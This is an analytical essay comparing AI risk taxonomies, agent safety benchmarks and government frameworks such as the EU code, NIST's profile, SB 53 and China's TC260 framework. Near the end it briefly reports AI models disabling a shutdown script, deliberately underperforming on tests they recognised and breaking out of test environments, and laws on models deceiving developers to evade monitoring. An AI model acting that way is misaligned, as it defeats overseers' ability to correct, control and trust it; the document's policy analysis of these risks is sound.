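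The swatting calls fit well into DeepMind's four areas, but those areas have no place for the checks that should have caught a problem. This gap matters for the transcription software, because a doctor who can't compare the text with a recording may act on an invented treatment instead of correcting it. Under the 2018 scheme, being unable to check the text would count as an assurance problem, in addition to whatever caused the invention.

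### Why the Waymo entry is uncertain

The public account of the November recall gives no technical cause. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports only that the problem arises in unusual circumstances and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

An earlier recall, in June, gives more detail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's submission to the US road safety regulator, describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them, which is a robustness failure. *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* reports that the recall also gave another possible cause, which is that the cars might enter a closure because they were "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards.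 A car that recognises a closure but gives it too little weight has a specification problem, since its priorities differ from what its designers want.

The excerpt of the recall notice in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* joins the two causes, missed signs and wrong priorities, with "and/or", so it is unclear how many incidents had each one. Cars that miss the signs need better recognition, but that might not stop cars with the wrong priorities from entering closures. Wrong priorities could also make the case misalignment rather than a mistake under Shah and colleagues' broad definition.

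Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide, which reduced the danger at once, whichever cause was responsible. Under the 2018 scheme, this would count as enforcement, a part of assurance. The repeated incidents also suggest a second assurance problem, because whoever checked the corrections made after May had not established that they would be enough.

A list that records only harm that has already happened would miss the closures. The recall over them involved no collisions, but it had led a state to ban the cars from its freeways, and the regulator worried that a car might hit a worker next time. Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where a car followed an officer's directions and something then blocked the officer from view. The company had already finished that repair on November 6.

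Incident records can be classified under several schemes at once. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes CSET's taxonomy of harms; Goals, Methods, and Failures, which covers the technical and process factors behind an incident; and the two MIT taxonomies, which cover causes and domains. A user could then find the Waymo case by its failure, even though it wouldn't appear in a search for injuries.

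### What developers write about their own models

Developers often publish a model with a model card, which describes what the model is for and where it falls short. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used these cards in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* to find out which risks developers have in mind. Harm lists mostly record the general worries of researchers and companies, whereas a model card covers a particular model and is written by people who have usually tested it.

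The researchers collected 461,181 cards from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, limitations or something similar, and developers had left the standard template unfilled in 52,983 of those. Removing these and other empty sections left 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total.

Those cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, but many developers had copied their text from other cards. The researchers kept one card from each set of duplicates and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to turn each risk into a short phrase. They then merged similar phrases, first with software and then by hand. This left 2,863 unique risks from 2,672 cards.

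The entries range from very specific to nearly useless. A user who reads "biases toward anime female characters" knows what to look for, but "makes mistakes" is too vague to help. Some entries describe an ability without a harm, such as "outputs realistic faces" for a video model. The researchers point out that this ability could lead to many different harms, so the entry doesn't help anyone decide what to prevent.

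GPT-4o also sorted the risks into the seven domains of the Domain Taxonomy. It classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if GPT-4o chose it at least twice. They compared the result with the AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 entries from 43 documents, and with 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database had recorded by January 2025.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Recorded incidents |
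|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | Not stated | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | Not stated | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers write mostly about bias and technical limits, which they can measure before releasing a model. This focus is partly reasonable, because those two domains account for about half of the recorded incidents. In one of these incidents, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

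The gap is much clearer for misuse, which makes up more than a fifth of incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions of risk. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. A developer testing a voice model on a laptop won't see anyone use it for a scam, and may not think about who else will download it.

Rao and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their claim that researchers overlook misuse too. Misuse makes up 17% of researchers' entries and 22% of incidents, a small difference given that the two sources count such different things. Newspapers may also be more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than a model that performs badly on long documents. The evidence of neglect is stronger for misinformation, whose share of researchers' entries is less than half its share of incidents.

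Socioeconomic and environmental harms show the large gap in the other direction. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers here, arguing that such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. That may well be right, but the incident count would also be low if researchers had exaggerated these harms.

### How copied warnings and missing categories change the results

The figures for developers include every copied warning, so if a thousand people adapt the same model and keep its card, one sentence about bias counts a thousand times. On average, each unique risk is mentioned about 13 times. The researchers kept the copies because the Repository and the incident reports also contain repetition. But researchers who independently describe the same risk have each thought about it, while someone who copies a model card may not have read it. The first column is therefore better evidence of what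 users will find in model cards than of what developers believe.

The results also depend on the mix of models. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face and are known for problems with discrimination and misinformation. A survey of model cards for speech generators might well produce different results.

Sorting the same risks with a different taxonomy changed the results. Rao and colleagues also sorted the catalog with DeepMind's harm list, which has no category for technical failures. Risks that did not clearly fit any category all went under "representation and toxicity", which made up more than 62% of the catalog, compared with 44% for the closest category in the Domain Taxonomy. A reader who saw only the harm list's results would have greatly overestimated how much developers worried about bias and offensive text, and missed many of their warnings about malfunction.

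### Forty benchmarks and an empty category

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* examines 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026 that test whether AI agents behave safely. It takes ten categories of risk from the literature and records which ones each benchmark mainly tests and which it touches on in passing. Some benchmarks mainly test more than one category, so the counts for main categories add up to more than 40.

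| Risk category | Benchmarks mainly devoted to it |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy and data | 6 |
| Instructions hidden in material the agent reads (prompt injection) | 5 |
| Misuse of tools by the agent | 5 |
| Harmful tasks at a user's request | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | 4 |
| Effects on the agent's surroundings | 3 |
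| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

Seven benchmarks partly cover robustness, but none focuses mainly on whether an agent acts on something it has made up, whether one early error spreads through a long plan, or whether the agent stays safe when a user rewords a request. The researchers suggest that a proper test would use at least five wordings of each request, include tasks of five or more steps, and repeat each run to see how much the results vary.

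The researchers suggest that these may be among the most common failures in practice, but the study doesn't measure how often they occur. Their search ended in March 2026, so later benchmarks may have begun to fill the gap.

The gap also depends on a narrow definition of robustness. Ortega and Maini's 2018 robustness category includes resistance to deliberate attack, so it would cover the five benchmarks on prompt injection and most of those on memory. Someone who sorted the 40 benchmarks into specification, robustness and assurance would put many of them under robustness, and might not notice that nearly all of those concerned attackers. The gap was visible in the finer list of ten because that list has separate categories for attacks.

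### Why a harm list alone could hide the gap

Suppose an agent asks for confirmation when a user says "transfer the money", but not when the user says "get this paid", and it sends $10,000 to the wrong account. On a harm list, this would count as financial loss. An auditor checking whether any benchmarks cover financial loss would find some in which agents commit fraud or obey an attacker's payment instructions. The auditor could then mark the category as covered, although none of them varies the wording of an ordinary request.

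Likewise, if the agent's inconsistency led it to reveal a patient's record, the harm would count under privacy, which has six benchmarks. A robustness failure can cause almost any kind of harm, so its effects are spread across the whole list. Because no category looks empty, people notice the missing tests only when they ask what failed.

A list of failures does not solve the problem, because a category with many benchmarks can still have gaps. Memory has seven benchmarks, and the six that cover only memory all test attacks. But an agent can also lose a safety instruction without being attacked. When its working memory fills up, it summarises what has happened so far, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The researchers say that this has already led agents to take destructive actions, and they found no benchmark for it. The category for effects on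 surroundings is similarly narrow, since almost all of its tests involve household robots.

All six privacy benchmarks test privacy together with something else, such as prompt injection or interactions between agents. A poor score could mean that the agent handles data carelessly or that it follows instructions from strangers, and both cause the same harm.

### Same category, different scores

The researchers also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the models would rank in a similar order on each. One benchmark tests harmful requests, two test prompt injection, and one tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target. The results for three of the models are below, given as the share of cases or score judged unsafe.

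| Model | Harmful requests (AgentHarm) | Prompt injection (AgentDojo) | Prompt injection (InjecAgent) | Breaking rules to reach a target (ODCV-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the models on harmful requests and rule-breaking, but the safest on AgentDojo. Labs have since released newer models, so the scores are of little use for choosing one today, but they are still a good reason to distrust any single score for "safety".

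The researchers measured the overall agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.10, no better than chance. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks measure independent kinds of safety, which is plausible but goes slightly beyond the data. Ten of the eleven models that completed all four benchmarks scored zero on InjecAgent and tied for first place, so its ranking could not agree with any other on the order of those ten.

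GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every case on one of the two prompt injection benchmarks and none on the other, although both benchmarks belong to the same category. A buyer who read that a model had "passed a prompt injection test" would need to know which test it was. A taxonomy can show that somebody has tested for a risk, but readers can tell little from the category name about what the test involved or how hard it was.

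### Do ethics and safety researchers study the same risks?

The division between lists of failures and lists of harms partly reflects a division between researchers. AI safety researchers often study how systems fail, while AI ethics researchers often study injustice and other harms to people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences, and the safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

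Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics papers used terms for racial disparity or for people having no way to challenge an automated decision, and only safety papers used terms for backdoor attacks and catastrophic risks. But both fields study poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and systems that nobody can explain.

Safety and ethics researchers often approach a shared problem differently. When a model meets data unlike its training data, safety researchers mostly ask how far its performance falls, while ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. If a bank's lending model started rejecting good applicants after many newcomers moved to a city, safety researchers would file this under robustness and ethics researchers would file it under discrimination. A thorough survey of either category could miss the other group's work on the same event.

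The study classed 95.4% of the safety and ethics papers as "disengaged" from the other field. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's arguments and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged. These papers may still study the same risks as the other field. For example, a safety paper about misleading benchmarks could be classed as disengaged even if ethics researchers had written about the same benchmarks.

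The category labels give a better measure of how much the two fields' subjects overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made one list of risks and remedies for ethics and another for safety, then labelled every paper using both lists. Among the disengaged papers, 17% of the labels on ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of the labels on safety papers came from the ethics list. The fields therefore overlap a fair amount in what they study, even though most of their papers do not discuss each other's positions.

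Many researchers study robustness, but few of them work with the people who study who gets hurt. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack. None of the 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields did, and neither did any of the 32 that openly attacked the other side. Both groups mostly discussed values and governance.

Treating risks separately can lead to bad advice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2021 proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making learning both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A team that took robustness from one list and privacy from another, and gave them to separate engineers, could find that the two solutions did not work together.

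The sample ends in July 2025 and deliberately leaves out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer area that tries to bring social science into safety research. One would expect to find people crossing the divide there, so the share of disengaged papers across all AI research on these subjects may be somewhat lower than in the sample.

### Grading incidents by severity

Most of the comparisons so far count risks or incidents without measuring their severity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* grades how severe each event in the AI Incident Database was on 13 kinds of harm. Ten come from CSET's earlier taxonomy, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

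A language model reads the reports of an incident and gives each kind of harm one of five grades, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Grading each harm separately avoids having to choose a single category. A swatting call could receive one grade for the physical danger of a raid and another for the family's distress, so its classification as fraud in the Domain Taxonomy would matter less.

The lowest grade, "negligible", also covers incidents with no reported harm of that kind. The Waymo closures and the boat-racing agent would presumably both get it for physical harm, so the grades would not distinguish a flaw in a video game from cars driving into a place where people were working. The scale measures harm that happened, as intended, but somebody deciding which cars to allow on a freeway would also need another source for what nearly happened.

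The tracker also can't record harms that build up over many events, and its makers give labour displacement as an example. If two hundred firms each decide not to replace one departing clerk because a chatbot can do the work, no single decision is likely to produce a news story or an incident report, though the combined effect on a town could be serious. Economists could look for this displacement in employment figures, but adding more incidents to the database would not reveal it. Growing dependence on AI for everyday judgements would be hard to record for the same reason.

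The database relies on voluntary reports of varying quality, so the tracker's makers advise users to treat trends as indicative. They also say that the model's agreement with a consensus of human experts is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts". They promise an article with the details, but the tracker's page gives no figure, which makes the claim hard to interpret. If two experts gave the same grade only 60% of the time, a model that matched that rate would still be unreliable for comparing one year with the next.

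### Would two people sort the same risk alike?

This uncertainty affects nearly every number in this section. If two careful people would categorize the same risk differently, a difference of a few percentage points between two sources may reflect only who did the sorting. Several of these projects report some kind of check, but the checks compare different things.

| Work | Who or what sorted the items | Result |
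|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Three students, working independently, compared with the final labels | 84.7% match for source and for harm, 67.3% for failure |
| Rao and colleagues | GPT-4o, compared with the AI Risk Repository's human labels | 83% match across seven domains |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, engagement scores | The two researchers, compared with a language model | Kappa of 0.48 and 0.38 at first, 0.68 and 0.62 after review |
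| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, risk labels | One researcher | No independent check |
| *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* | One researcher, with three language models looking for errors | No second person sorted them independently |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The first pair of figures for the engagement scores therefore shows moderate agreement at best. The second pair is higher, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reached it by reading the model's reasons and changing their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. Although this is a sensible way to correct errors, it makes the second pair a poor measure of independent agreement.

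The 83% match in the second row is the most encouraging result for the Domain Taxonomy, since random guessing among its seven domains would be right about 14% of the time. But it compares one language model with one set of human labels, so it doesn't show how often people would agree with each other. The model could also reproduce the Repository's labels for reasons that another person would dispute.

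The Repository's human coders and GPT-4o disagreed about an entry on the risk that an ideal system poses when somebody uses it for a purpose its creators did not intend. The coders placed it under AI system safety, and GPT-4o placed it under misuse. Rao and colleagues reasonably decline to call the model wrong, because the categories overlap. But if both answers are acceptable, the percentages for the two domains depend on a choice that the definitions don't settle.

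In the benchmark study, the three language models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries. The researchers warn that this probably overstates the reliability of their labels, because the models saw the existing answers before judging them. Human reviewers also tend to be influenced by the labels they are checking.

The most useful missing evidence would come from a test in which several people sort the same hundred or so incidents under the three-way split, the Domain Taxonomy and DeepMind's four areas. They would have had no part in designing the schemes and would work alone from the written definitions. Comparing their answers would show which scheme people apply most consistently and which categories they confuse. ATBench comes closest, but it used its own labels, simulated events and only 50 cases. The article promised for the MIT tracker should add a figure for severity, but judging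 severity is different from choosing a category.

The test should include cases with uncertain causes. Many people would probably agree that the swatting calls were misuse. The Waymo closures would be harder to classify. The organisers could give some participants only the news reports and others the recall documents as well. If the two groups disagreed, the problem would be the evidence, and a better definition of "robustness" would not fix it.

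Even perfect agreement on categories wouldn't show that a taxonomy is useful. None of the studies in this section measured whether teams that use a taxonomy find more problems before release, or whether their products cause less harm. Researchers could start by giving similar teams the same product to review, some with a list of failures, some with a list of harms and some with no list. They could then compare what each group found with the problems that users later reported.

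## Which categories governments and regulators have adopted

Governments have written categories of risk into laws and codes without waiting for evidence that taxonomies reduce harm, and these categories can decide what a company has to do. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. That July the European Union published a code of practice under which developers must assess "harmful manipulation". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, now has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) explained at the release that the document shows how the company's practices fit the European code and a Californian law, so the code is the most likely reason for the tiers.

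### Three classes in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks by cause, much as DeepMind does with its four areas, but it combines misalignment and mistakes into one category, "malfunctions".

| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Crime using AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
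| Malfunctions | Unreliable performance; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market; effects on human autonomy |

The 2025 edition had 13 such headings, and the new edition has eight. It no longer has separate headings for bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration or the gap between countries in AI research, and it adds one for human autonomy. The change reflects a narrower focus on emerging risks from the most capable systems. A minister who used the headings as an agenda might wrongly conclude that the report had found less discrimination or fewer leaks of personal data.

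The report reviews evidence and imposes no duties. Its three broad classes suit that purpose because they are easy to remember and nobody has to test a product against them.

### Four specified risks in Europe

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has to be more exact. It helps developers comply with the AI Act, which places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", in the Act's sense of large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess:

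- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The list mixes organising principles. Cyber offence is mostly misuse, while loss of control is a system failure. The four risks are more alike in scale, since each could hurt a great many people.

For each risk on the list, a developer has to work out how the harm could come about, test the model, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity, and compare the result with tiers it defined beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) to show what a company's plan might look like. In a later version, METR (2025) explains that the code's second, third and fourth commitments concern assessing systemic risks,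 and the fifth and sixth concern reducing them.

The drafters knew this, and they cut the list from six entries in the first draft, in November 2024, to four in the final version. They removed large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research.

A developer must also look for other systemic risks. It starts from five broad types of harm, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers what its model can do, how the model tends to behave and how people will use it. The developer should treat any risk that meets the Act's definition the same way as the four specified risks.

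That definition is narrow. Suppose many users of a chatbot become emotionally dependent on it. This could well be a risk to public health, but people also become attached to much weaker chatbots, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The same argument applies to discrimination, since simple hiring programs discriminated long before large language models existed. Weapons and cyberattacks fit the definition more easily because a more capable model plainly gives an attacker more help.

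Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by some other means that it complies with the Act. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

### Twelve risks from NIST

NIST, the US standards institute, published its generative AI profile in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They are:

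- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation (false statements that a model presents confidently)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

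NIST's list mixes different kinds of items, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues object to. Confabulation is a failure, obscene content is close to a harm, and a badly chosen component from a supplier is a cause. NIST compensates by attaching more than 200 suggested actions and marking which risks each one addresses, so a company worried about confabulation can find the relevant actions.

NIST's profile is voluntary, though laws can give it some force. Texas, for example, offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations of its AI law through an internal review, if they substantially comply with the profile.

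The list can also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the general framework. Three of the profile's 12 entries (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) deal with those subjects. If NIST deleted those entries, a Texas company relying on the defence would have less to do, even though its product would be no safer.

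### Damage thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the risks it covers mainly by the amount of damage. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

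Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The threshold makes the law easier to apply but excludes many harms. Suppose fraudsters used a model to take $20,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners. The total loss would be $2 billion, but the law would probably not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the loss would come from many separate frauds and people would be directing the model. Prosecutors could still charge the fraudsters, and California has other laws on consumer protection.

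New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined harm using a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments changed the definition to match California's, so companies don't have to prepare two frameworks, but any gap in California's definition also exists in New York's.

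### China's three classes

China, by contrast, has made its list longer. In September, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which sorts risks by where they arise. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

| Class | Where the risk arises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
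| Inherent | In the model, algorithm, data or computing facilities | Invented output, poisoned training data, stolen model weights |
| Application | In the use of AI as a tool | An agent with too many permissions, a robot that injures someone |
| Derivative | In AI's wider effects on society | Disruption of social structures, damage to the environment, escape from human control |

The inherent class alone has 17 entries, in four groups. One entry concerns countries that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. This is a real risk for a Chinese company that can't buy the chips it needs. The entry would be hard to imagine in an American document, because an American official would probably describe the same export controls as a way to reduce risk. AIR 2024 found political differences of this kind between governments' rules in 2024,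 and they persist.

The classes overlap. An attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory creates an inherent risk under "data poisoning" and an application risk under the agent's "memory and storage". TC260 also describes models that broke out of their test environments and attacked real systems, apparently referring to incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. It classifies this as unexpected model behaviour, an inherent risk, but also lists an application risk for agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative. Because the framework gives separate countermeasures for each class, a developer and a company that deploys its model could each assume that the other was responsible for a risk that falls into both.

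TC260 grades the risks on its long list to set priorities among them. The committee introduced the grades in the 2025 edition, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 grades a risk by the setting in which people use the system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and matches countermeasures to the grade. Transcription software that invents text would therefore warrant a higher grade in a national hospital network than in a sales office, the distinction that François and colleagues wanted.

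In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes the framework, which is not law, as a benchmark that regulators may use when they oversee companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly calls the first edition a "toolbox", valuable mainly as groundwork for more detailed rules. An entry in the framework can therefore be an early sign that a legal duty will follow.

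Officials have a fairly clear idea of how checking should work. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet 央广网. But in the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, says China still lacks regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These are among the most technical entries on the list, and regulators can't do much to spot-check them without tests.

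### Agents on the main list and in an appendix

The 2026 edition's main list has four entries for agents, covering their identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, use of tools, and memory. Four more entries cover robots and other "embodied" AI. Wen explains the change by noting that agents' actions in virtual space now affect the physical world.

TC260 evidently thought four entries were too few, because it added an appendix with a separate framework for managing the risks of agents. The appendix takes up nine pages in Chinese, nearly as many as the classification of all AI risks. This partly supports the case for separate lists for agents, but the committee also kept agents on the general list, so someone who reads only that list will still learn that the risks exist.

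Other official bodies have concluded that agents need their own documents. Three Chinese government departments issued a policy on agents in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first to treat agents systematically as a subject of governance in their own right. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a major Chinese standards body has mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. Singapore keeps IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as a separate document. It published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

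### The texts compared

| Document | Categories | Organising principle | What follows in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 3 classes, 8 headings | Cause | Evidence for policymakers, no duties |
| EU Code of Practice | 4 specified risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Mixed, limited to large-scale risks | A voluntary way to meet binding duties to assess and reduce systemic risks |
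| NIST generative AI profile | 12 risks | Mixed | Voluntary actions, sometimes a legal defence |
| China's Framework 3.0 | 3 classes, with 17 entries in the first alone | Where the risk arises | Guidance, and a benchmark for regulators |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 1 class of catastrophic risk, covering 3 kinds of incident | Amount of damage, then what the model does | Binding duties to publish a framework and report incidents |

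Of these documents, the ones that can lead to fines have the shortest lists. There are too few documents to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a company facing a penalty will want to know exactly what it has to assess. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces a project that maps over 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks and other subjects, and researchers could use it to look for the pattern on a larger scale.

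### Short lists and long ones

Uuk and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach to the European code in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They started from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and searched for academic writing on risks of that size. The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers screened these, and 86 qualified for the review.

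They drew 13 categories from these: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also identified 50 sources of risk, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility.

On a generous reading, the code's four risks correspond to five of the 13 categories. Loss of control matches "control", CBRN weapons match "warfare", cyber offence falls under "security", and manipulation covers part of both "information" and "democracy". The other eight categories have no counterpart among the specified risks. They include some of the harms that most worry the public, such as job losses, and some that the Act's recitals mention, such as discrimination.

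The case for the short list is that regulators can enforce it. A developer can ask biologists to test whether a model helps with a dangerous virus, and a regulator can read the results. It is hard to think of a comparable test for "irreversible change", which Uuk and colleagues describe as profound, negative, long-term change to social structures, cultural norms and relationships. No single developer causes such change or could measure it before a release. A developer that checked each of the 50 sources against each of the 13 risks would have 650 pairs to consider, and would probably write only a sentence about most of them.

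Uuk and colleagues arranged their long list alphabetically, not by danger, and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. One entry, "Governance", means that AI is inherently difficult to govern. This difficulty makes other risks hard to reduce, and a developer could hardly be asked to fix it. The paper presents the taxonomy as groundwork for setting priorities, so a regulator would still have to set them.

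The argument against the short list is that companies address the risks it names and little else. The contents page of OpenAI's framework lists tiers only for the code's four risks. This is weak evidence, because the framework also has a section on identifying systemic risks, and OpenAI may have looked for a fifth and reasonably found none. But finding a new risk creates more work for a developer, so the rule for finding other risks relies on developers who have an incentive not to find any.

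Thresholds have a related weakness, because somebody has to judge whether a model could foreseeably contribute to 50 deaths, often without past cases to go on. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue that governments often can't estimate how likely or severe an AI risk is. They recommend a guide that advises policymakers to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and keep the capacity to adapt. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better protected against an AI-assisted cyberattack, even if nobody had listed that attack as a risk. But most of this work falls to hospitals, banks and governments, so it can't replace duties on developers.

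A short binding list with a way to extend it seems the best of these designs. The European code has that structure, but it relies too much on developers to extend the list. A regulator could use a longer list, such as the one by Uuk and colleagues, to choose which risk to add next, and add it once somebody has worked out how to test for it. Large-scale discrimination would be an obvious candidate, since the drafters have already considered it and auditors know how to measure it.

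### Specification, robustness and assurance in official texts

None of these documents uses DeepMind's 2018 split into specification, robustness and assurance as its main division, but all three appear in some form, sometimes as risks and sometimes as remedies.

| Document | Specification | Robustness | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Framework 3.0 | Risk: behaviour that departs from expectations | Risk: weak robustness | Risk: poor explainability |
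| EU Code of Practice | Source of risk: misalignment with human intent | Source of risk if performance is unreliable; remedy when safeguards withstand attack | Remedy: evaluation and monitoring |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Part of loss of control | Part of unreliable performance | Remedy: monitoring and other safeguards |
| NIST generative AI profile | No entry of its own | Partly under information security | Remedy: testing, monitoring and documentation |
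| SB 53 | Partly under evading control | No entry of its own | Deceiving the developer to get around monitoring can be a reportable incident |

TC260 comes closest to the engineers' view. Its first class covers defects in the technology itself, regardless of whom they harm. Under "behaviour that departs from expectations", it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, or deliberately did badly on a test because they recognised that they were being tested. In its entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 criticises developers of closed models for designing safeguards that outsiders can't easily audit, and warns that users of open models may remove the safeguards.

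Because the Chinese framework treats poor explainability as a risk, a hospital using a diagnostic model that nobody understands would have something to fix even if the model had never made a mistake. If explainability were treated only as a remedy, the hospital could argue that there was no harm to remedy. The Chinese approach is more cautious, but it may lead people to spend money explaining a harmless model.

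SB 53's treatment of assurance is more unusual. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody gets hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or injury, so a model that openly ignored its controls without hurting anyone might go unreported.
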